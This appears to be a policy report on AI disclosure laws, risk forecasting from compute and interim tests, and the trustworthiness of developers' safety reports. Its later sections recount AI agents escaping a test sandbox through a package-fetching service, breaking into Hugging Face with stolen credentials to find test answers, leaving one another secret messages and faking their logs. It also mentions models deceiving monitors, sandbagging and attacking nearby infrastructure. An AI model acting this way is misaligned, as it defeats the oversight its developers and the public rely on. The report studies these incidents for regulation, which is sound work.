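The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

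These calendar deadlines are for hiring people and writing standards, so outsiders won't learn anything about a particular model on either date. They do make it easy to check whether the companies keep their promises, because anyone can ask on 1 January which of the six have named an auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hasn't named one won't be fined.

Congress could replace some of this with law. On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford presented a transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Congress has not passed the bill, so no developer has to follow it yet.

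An earlier letter from the same four senators, published by Senator Britt's office, suggests what they want. It compares system cards to nutrition labels and asks companies to keep monitoring their models and to publish new developments that affect security and users' safety. A duty to keep reporting after launch would add little to what outsiders know before release.

Two House proposals also focus on release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Another bill would have the FTC, working with several other agencies, set disclosure requirements for the largest models (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). FedScoop reports on a House transparency bill that would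 require documentation of testing, data and training compute before a model is deployed commercially, and continuing transparency throughout its life.

If a federal law passes, California and New York can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of their own. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it requires independent audits, so a federal law without that requirement would leave developers with at least one extra set of duties in Illinois.

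### One model on the calendar

To see how these rules fit together, suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model in 2027 and plans to sell it in the United States and Europe. The company has signed the European Code and sends its state summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. Its staff use the model for 42 days before launch, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. After the first 28 days, the company also lets some American customers try the model on their own work.

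| Date in 2027 | What happens | What regulators learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company reserves 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the model | By 25 January, the European Commission knows that the model is coming and how much compute it will use | Nothing, unless the Commission lists the model |
| 1 February | Training starts | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 1 June | Pre-training ends, after several rounds of lighter tests | Nothing new, unless the Commission asks for the results | Nothing |
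| 14 June | Staff start using the model | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 25 June | The company discovers that the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that sharply raises the risk of a catastrophe | New York and Illinois get a report by 28 June, and California by 10 July | Nothing |
| 30 June | The quarter ends | The three states get summaries of any assessment of internal use | Nothing |
| 12 July | The first customers get access | The states can read the published transparency report | The same report, with summaries of the risk assessments |
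| 26 July | The company launches the model in both markets | The Commission gets the Model Report, or an interim one with the rest by 16 August | The launch announcement and perhaps a summary of the Model Report |

If companies only had to announce their launches, the two right-hand columns would be empty until 26 July, and the company would decide what to put in them that day. Existing law therefore gives regulators a good deal more information, and in this case gives the public two weeks' notice, but only because there are early customers.

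In the invented case, the Commission learns of the model 182 days before launch, but no regulator receives evidence of how it behaves until 28 days before launch. That is too late for the defenders, who need 60 days to prepare. Federal testers might get access somewhat earlier if the company volunteered for the framework in the June 2026 executive order. If they received the model the full 30 days before the first customers, they would have it on 12 June, 44 days before launch.

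The dates are also fairly lucky. If staff had started using the model on 1 July and everything else had also happened 17 days later, the launch would have been on 12 August, 49 days before the next quarterly summary reached the states on 30 September. The incident report would still have arrived before the launch, but most models won't produce an incident that meets the definition.

No regulator receives all of this information. The compute figure goes to the European Commission, the internal-use summary goes to the states, and the company keeps the interim results unless somebody asks for them. California and Illinois allow their officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but only New York's law expressly lets an office share the internal-use summaries with other governments.

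The public has to wait much longer for news of the incident. California and New York produce annual reports that combine anonymised information about incidents, so readers would not learn which company's model was involved. The next reports after the June in this example would be due on 1 January 2028, when the model would have been on sale for five months. The reports do not have to include anything from the internal-use summaries.

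If the company decided never to release the model, the last two rows would not apply. The states would still receive their confidential summaries, but the public would learn nothing under these laws, except possibly from an anonymous entry about the incident.

The state penalties are too small to change much on their own. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while its largest possible EU fine would be $600 million. In the previous section's example, a dangerous test result cost the developer $200 million in delays. If money were all that mattered, such a company would rather pay a state's fine than report the result. Companies have other reasons to comply, including the risk of shareholder lawsuits once they are listed. But regulators in California and New York shouldn't rely on the fine to ensure that a company reporting no dangerous results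 for a quarter actually had none.

### One report for several regulators

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has tried to fill the gap around internal use without waiting for new legislation. Its paper *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out a single standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The institute wrote it mainly for the evaluation and safety teams who produce these reports, and also for the regulators and auditors who judge them.

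Under the standard, whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it writes a report in which it argues that this use is safe. The reports would all use the same grid of two routes to harm, one of which is an employee misusing the model, and three risk factors, which must all be present for harm to occur. The developer gives evidence for each of the six combinations of route and risk factor. To save work, it can generally limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model.

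The standard would solve the problem with "any assessment" because each important new model would come with a written argument that a regulator could ask to see. If the argument showed that even one of the three risk factors was firmly under control, the regulator would have a specific claim to check. A common format would also let officials compare companies, which is difficult when each company chooses its own tests and headings. Illinois's later law has a rule on internal use so close to California's that the same report should work there too.

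In the invented timeline, the company would have written this report by 14 June, when its staff started using the model, 16 days before the quarterly summary and 42 days before the launch. But the laws don't require the company to send the report that day. It could wait until the end of the quarter, which could fall after the launch if staff had started using the model early in the quarter. The institute's suggested 14-day deadline for updates would help if it also applied to the first report on a new model. The states would then have received the report by 28 June, even if there had been no incident.

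Existing law already lets a developer offer to report within 14 days of first internal use and again at the end of every quarter, because California, New York and Illinois all accept "another reasonable schedule" in place of quarterly summaries. The developer would only have to notify California, but New York and Illinois would have to agree, and they seem to have little reason to refuse. However, the offer would be voluntary, and developers with the most worrying internal models have the least reason to make it.

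A shared standard can't merge the deadlines, because Europe's Model Report is still due when the model goes on sale. It also wouldn't help independent forecasters much. The institute expects companies to publish a summary, but the American laws would let a company keep its whole report on internal use confidential.

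## Do compute figures and interim tests predict a model's risk?

Under existing law, the European Commission can learn a model's compute months before launch, and a few American states can learn something about how staff use it. These reports help a forecaster only if they predict harm, which requires that more compute makes models more capable, that more capable models are better at dangerous tasks such as hacking, and that models better at those tasks do more damage. Researchers have tested the first of these links many times but have hardly tested the last.

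### From compute to general ability

Researchers usually test the first link by fitting a formula to small models and checking how well it predicts the results of larger ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used training runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the benchmark scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below three percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often a model solves a problem within one attempt or within a hundred. Its forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, but the error grew when the fit used only smaller models.

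These results seem encouraging because a developer's next frontier model will rarely use a hundred times the compute of its last. But the first study excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores are too noisy. If smaller models lack a dangerous skill entirely, a forecaster using this method has no usable scores to fit.

Such formulas may be unreliable even for ordinary tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance closely followed the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found these formulas hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers built them from small models.

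Outsiders have a harder job than developers because they don't know the training recipe. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the scores of the best models, fitting each method to earlier models and testing it on later ones. They had 38 models and six benchmarks. Two of the methods went straight from compute or release date to a score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, or a single score combined from other benchmarks. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

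| Starting from | Direct | Through the Arena rating | Through the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used the release date, not compute. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the date reflects better training methods as well as bigger runs. When they predicted the scores of all the models instead of only the best ones, compute did better than the date, with an error of 10 points compared with 15. A compute figure may therefore help most in telling a large model from a small one of about the same age. The table is rough because it is based on few frontier models and counts only pre-training compute.

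A February 2025 paper forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so that forecast was a little high. The Cybench forecast looks too low, because Anthropic had already reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though with ten attempts at each challenge.

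### From general ability to a dangerous skill

Even for ordinary abilities, a model's score on one test only loosely predicts its score on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was 0.72, so one score explains about half of the variation in the other. A model that scored 80% on the software tasks would have a predicted science score of 87%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 100%. Anthropic's models tended to do worse at science than their coding scores predicted and Google's tended to do better, so knowing the developer helps. A forecaster predicting hacking ability from a general benchmark should expect at least this much error.

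Predictions of a new model's capabilities are more accurate when it is compared with a recent model than with an old one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted how capable newer models were by having AI judges compare their work on science tasks with that of older reference models. For models from early 2026, the prediction error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. An interim report should therefore compare the unfinished model with the developer's latest public one, on the same tests.

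Forecasters also need a warning sign well before the danger appears. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that safety plans assume the compute gap between an early ability and the dangerous one it leads to is large enough for testers to notice the early one first. They argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 72%. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden leap, even if the model's skill had improved steadily. Real steps aren't independent and a model can often retry, but testers will still get earlier warning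 from a report that gives the number of steps completed than from one that gives only "passed" or "failed".

### What a half-trained model shows

Interim tests can also make a model look much weaker than it will be when finished. During pre-training, the learning rate sets how much each batch of data changes the model. Developers often lower it near the end, and scores can then rise quickly. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), evaluation scores climbed gradually until the learning rate began to fall after about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply.

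*EvoLM* (2025) found that snapshots taken at 20 or 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse than models that had completed a full training schedule on the same amount of data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that scores also vary widely from one snapshot to the next while the learning rate is high, and that averaging the weights of several recent snapshots gave a stronger reading without finishing the run. A developer could average snapshots this way for an interim report, and should at least state whether it had lowered the learning rate before the test.

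Post-training adds more uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that benchmark tests of an early-stage model might be uninformative before fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) separates a base model's first score from how quickly it improves with further training, because a model can start strong and gain little. The worrying case for a forecaster is a model that scores low at first but then learns very fast.

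Nearly finished models can also change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. With only ten attempts, the improvement on the first range could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the result on the second.

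### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the sort of jump in capability that a disclosure schedule is supposed to warn of. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

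*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the cyber range and expected it to last much longer. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although it had automated controls. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. But they had no login details or internet access. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so the true gap between the models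 may be smaller than in the test, where one never succeeded and the other always did.

The range could not have given advance warning, because the models beat it the first time AISI used it. There was some earlier evidence of the models' abilities, though. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had predicted that a rival would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills. But a little over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the same attack in 2 of 10 runs, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

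Forecasts based on trends in test results would have been too low for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two models then exceeded both trends. They also succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so this set of tests could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

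OpenAI gave the best warning. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model can meet that threshold by, for example, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The tests were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

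So a forecaster had at least 25 days' notice before the release, and 116 days before AISI published its result. An interim test triggered the report, and OpenAI chose to publish it. A compute figure played no part, and neither did a quarterly schedule, since the June quarter had ended five weeks before the announcement and the September quarter had almost eight weeks left. This strongly supports a capability trigger, but it is only one case, and a company more worried about its rivals might have waited.

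The choice of test mattered a great deal. The security company Irregular compared the two models for OpenAI in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

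A developer that reported only the results on short network attacks could have truthfully presented GPT-6 Astra as a modest improvement. Tests on long scenarios and real systems showed a much larger one. Even so, Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, while AISI describes success against a network with strong controls. OpenAI's threshold depends on what counts as "hardened", so a schedule that used it would need to define the term.

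### From a dangerous skill to real harm

The last link is the hardest to study, because researchers can't ethically let people attempt the harm. The closest thing in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from that summer.

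Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), which is unsurprising with so few completions. The trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 other measures of success. A statistical model of how far people got through each task estimated an 81% to 96% chance of some benefit from AI.

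The result is evidence against a very large effect in novices, but not against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference at most about a quarter of the time. The result is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about models released since.

Computer-based tests gave much more alarming results than the laboratory trial. In a study by Scale Labs and several partners, novices with AI beat trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. A forecaster might have concluded from those scores alone that a beginner with a chatbot was close to making a virus. The laboratory trial is better evidence about that danger, but such a trial would be hard to fit into a disclosure schedule. Eight weeks of laboratory work is longer than the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first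 internal use and its announcement, and Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended.

The damage a model does in cyber security depends on its behaviour as well as its skill. After its models attacked other organisations in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests. Astra, which is far more skilled, never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59%. Astra was safer by these measures despite being the better hacker, so a forecast based on skill alone would have ranked the two models the wrong way round for some kinds of harm.

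However, models may notice that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. They may also deliberately do badly at a task, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. Both possibilities make reassuring results less reliable, whether the test measures behavior or ability. They cast less doubt on alarming results, because a model that breaks into a network during a test must have the skill to do so.

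Each link in the chain adds uncertainty. If all three links had a correlation of 0.72, the same as between the two benchmarks, and each depended only on the link before it, compute and harm would have a correlation of 0.37, and compute would explain about 14% of the variation in harm. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the last correlation, but they show why an incident report or a long hacking test should usually change a risk forecast more than a compute figure does.

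### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent past records, gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Their Brier scores on this question were about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One question is weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill, but AISI's trend estimates and Anthropic's guess about its rivals also predicted slower progress than occurred.

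Forecasts have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that early in the year he had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that much larger reinforcement learning runs might raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. After GPT-5's release, he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate but had involved no very large jumps. People at the labs could see how those runs were going long before he could.

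The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year, and has published its reasons. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

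The evidence behind the August forecast was thin. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding about twice as fast. His sources included a METR study with speedup estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low. He also drew on a private estimate of 1.7 times for research work as a whole and an internal Anthropic survey with an average of 4 times.

METR published an estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

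To update its forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by then. In those futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group combined these results with its own judgement and now also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

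Most of this revision rests on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress. At 1.3, if AI still accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, and the case for such a large revision would mostly disappear. Nobody can score the new forecasts yet. Still, the revision shows that these forecasters lacked information about research speed inside the labs. In December they had lengthened their forecasts partly because of a guess about that speed, and eleven months later they reversed the change because of a measurement of it. Regular filings on automated research would have let them correct the guess in stages.

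### Forecasts with and without the reports

None of this measures how much interim reports would improve forecasts, but an experiment could. Several developers would give an organiser their interim reports for each new model, in confidence. For each model, the organiser would randomly divide the forecasters into three groups. One would see only public information, another would also get the compute figures and training dates, and the third would get the interim tests and incidents as well. All forecasts would stay private until launch so that the first group couldn't learn from the third.

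An outsider would need to be able to check the answer to each question, such as whether the released model will complete at least half of its runs on a named cyber range. Someone other than the developer should run the final tests, which should differ from those in the interim reports. Otherwise the experiment would only measure whether a model gets the same score twice. Forecasters could update their answers every week, and the organiser would score each forecaster's last answer from at least 60 days before launch, when defenders still had time to act. The questions should cover the model with and without its safeguards, because a developer that finds a danger early may fix it, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

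The main obstacle to the experiment is the small number of models. In the invented case, the interim test improved the expected Brier score from 0.149 to 0.107. But results vary so much between models that, with one yes-or-no question each, the experiment would need about 160 models for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Google would take more than five years to release that many, even at its autumn pace. Asking for numerical scores on several skills would help, but less than it seems, because a model that surprises people at one skill often surprises them at others.

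A faster version would use models that developers have already released. The developers still have the old interim results, and an AI forecaster whose training data ended before a launch could make its forecast with and without those results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) did something similar with news. It had agents built on eight models make forecasts as if on past dates. Letting them look things up improved every model's score, by an average of 3.4 points on an index based on the Brier score, and the best agents then matched the market consensus. Their mistakes included trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements. A forecaster could make the same mistake if a leak contradicted a developer's filing.

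Regulators could use the comparison between the groups to decide what to ask for. If forecasters who had the compute figures did no better than those with only public information, governments could keep using compute to decide which companies must report, and otherwise focus on long hacking scenarios, incident logs and measures of automated research.

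## Can outsiders trust the reports?

Interim tests and incident logs improve a forecast only if developers publish them on time and don't leave out unfavorable findings. Leading companies have been promising to publish safety information since 2023, so outsiders can judge them by their record. Most known failures are late, missing or vague documents. Proven lies are rare, but outsiders also have few ways to detect them.

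### Late and missing documents

Google and OpenAI both told the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the safety results. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer noted. Google said the March release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The White House commitment arguably set no deadline, so Google may not have broken it. But for several weeks, nobody outside Google knew whether the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

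xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to finish it within three months. The next version came out in August.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

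OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk forecasters most needed information about in a summer when OpenAI's agents kept escaping.

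An earlier allegation was harder to judge. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a "high" cyber rating, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Anyone can quickly check whether a system card contains a risk tier, but deciding whether OpenAI owed those safeguards requires interpreting an ambiguous sentence and judging how autonomous the model was.

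OpenAI has also started to publish some bad news sooner. On 16 September it released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases from the previous six months (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). In 27 instances during training, an unreleased model wrote in effect manipulative instructions to itself in the summaries it used to continue long tasks. OpenAI says it wants to publish such reports faster, even before it has explained or fixed the behaviour. Earlier reporting is useful to forecasters, but OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish.

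*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Training compute was among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed a compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter that year and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%, which is more telling. The index measures only whether a company disclosed something, not whether it was true.

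### The first year of SB 53

California's law replaced some of these promises with legal duties in January 2026, but it gave the state few ways to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reported that seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

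In their November study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the law as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. They also think California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, shows why getting this information to the government is urgent.

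### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment, whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using methods that included stolen credentials. About 700 agents took part.

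Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had carried it out. The public therefore heard first from the victim, which could report the attack only because it had noticed the intrusion.

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. Because nobody had been hurt, the attack could qualify only as deception, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for that one by one in July:

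| What the law requires | Reason to think the attack qualified | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | Outsiders didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide this |
| It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies | The attack did begin during a test |
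| The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents broke into a real company by themselves | Nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited |

In late August, investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the first condition look much easier to meet, but the state had announced its view more than two weeks earlier. Arnold and Llerena had already identified the flaw in the law: a company may need an investigation to find out whether it has to report, even though the report is meant to start the investigation.

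OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September. It isn't clear that it had to. The EU's duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European rules cover more kinds of harm than the American ones. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which gives companies less reason to delay filing while they get legal advice.

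### Writing a better threshold

California's deception category is narrow partly because an incident must meet every condition. Suppose a company's lawyers think an incident has a 60% chance of meeting each of three conditions, independently of the others. There is then a 22% chance that a law requiring all three applies, compared with 94% for a law requiring at least one.

Arnold and Llerena would still require reports of deception and loss of control, but would no longer limit reporting to them. They would add events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. GovAI would include near misses and anything a model does during training, testing or internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the large developers, instead wants specific thresholds tied to concrete harms. It worries that vague duties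 would make companies report inconsistently and discourage them from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

The Forum is right that a threshold should be specific, but it doesn't have to be based on harm. One possible trigger is a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computer. Staff can establish that without deciding what the model intended. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, as would an incident in May, discovered by outside researchers, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

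A trigger that also covered access to forbidden systems inside the company would produce far more reports. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.01% for getting round network restrictions in training, for instance, 300,000 episodes would include 30 cases. A regulator would find the total useful in a quarterly report, but doesn't need 30 separate notices.

Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. A regulator would also want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A company can't answer all of that in the first few days after an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a fast report would interfere with containing the incident, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. This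 also answers the Forum's complaint that deadlines often assume a company has already found the cause.

In addition to reporting, GovAI proposes independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a pilot of legal protection for companies that come forward early and candidly. Preserving data is easy to overlook but essential when agents fake their own logs.

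### Comparing each document with the last one

Anyone can check whether a company has changed its promises, but few people have the patience to do it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with an account but no marked-up text, someone who read only the account couldn't identify 64% of the 392 material changes. If the company gets credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed, the figure falls to 30%.

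Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. For example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability in a revision that removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research.

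Language models did much of the coding in the study, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. The finding that most changes were weakenings held up when different models did the coding.

California already requires a company to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. Zhu proposes that the company also list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic has come close to this for five of its seven revisions by publishing a marked-up copy, but it didn't publish one for the largest revision.

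By comparing a company's scheduled reports, a reader can notice that a test has disappeared, that "we will" has become "we may", or that the company has restated an old figure. But the comparison won't reveal a lie that the company repeats every quarter.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

An auditor can see internal records and compare what a company did with what it promised, and so would settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards much better than outsiders can. But if the company has quietly weakened a promise, an auditor who doesn't also read old versions of the framework will judge the company by the weaker version.

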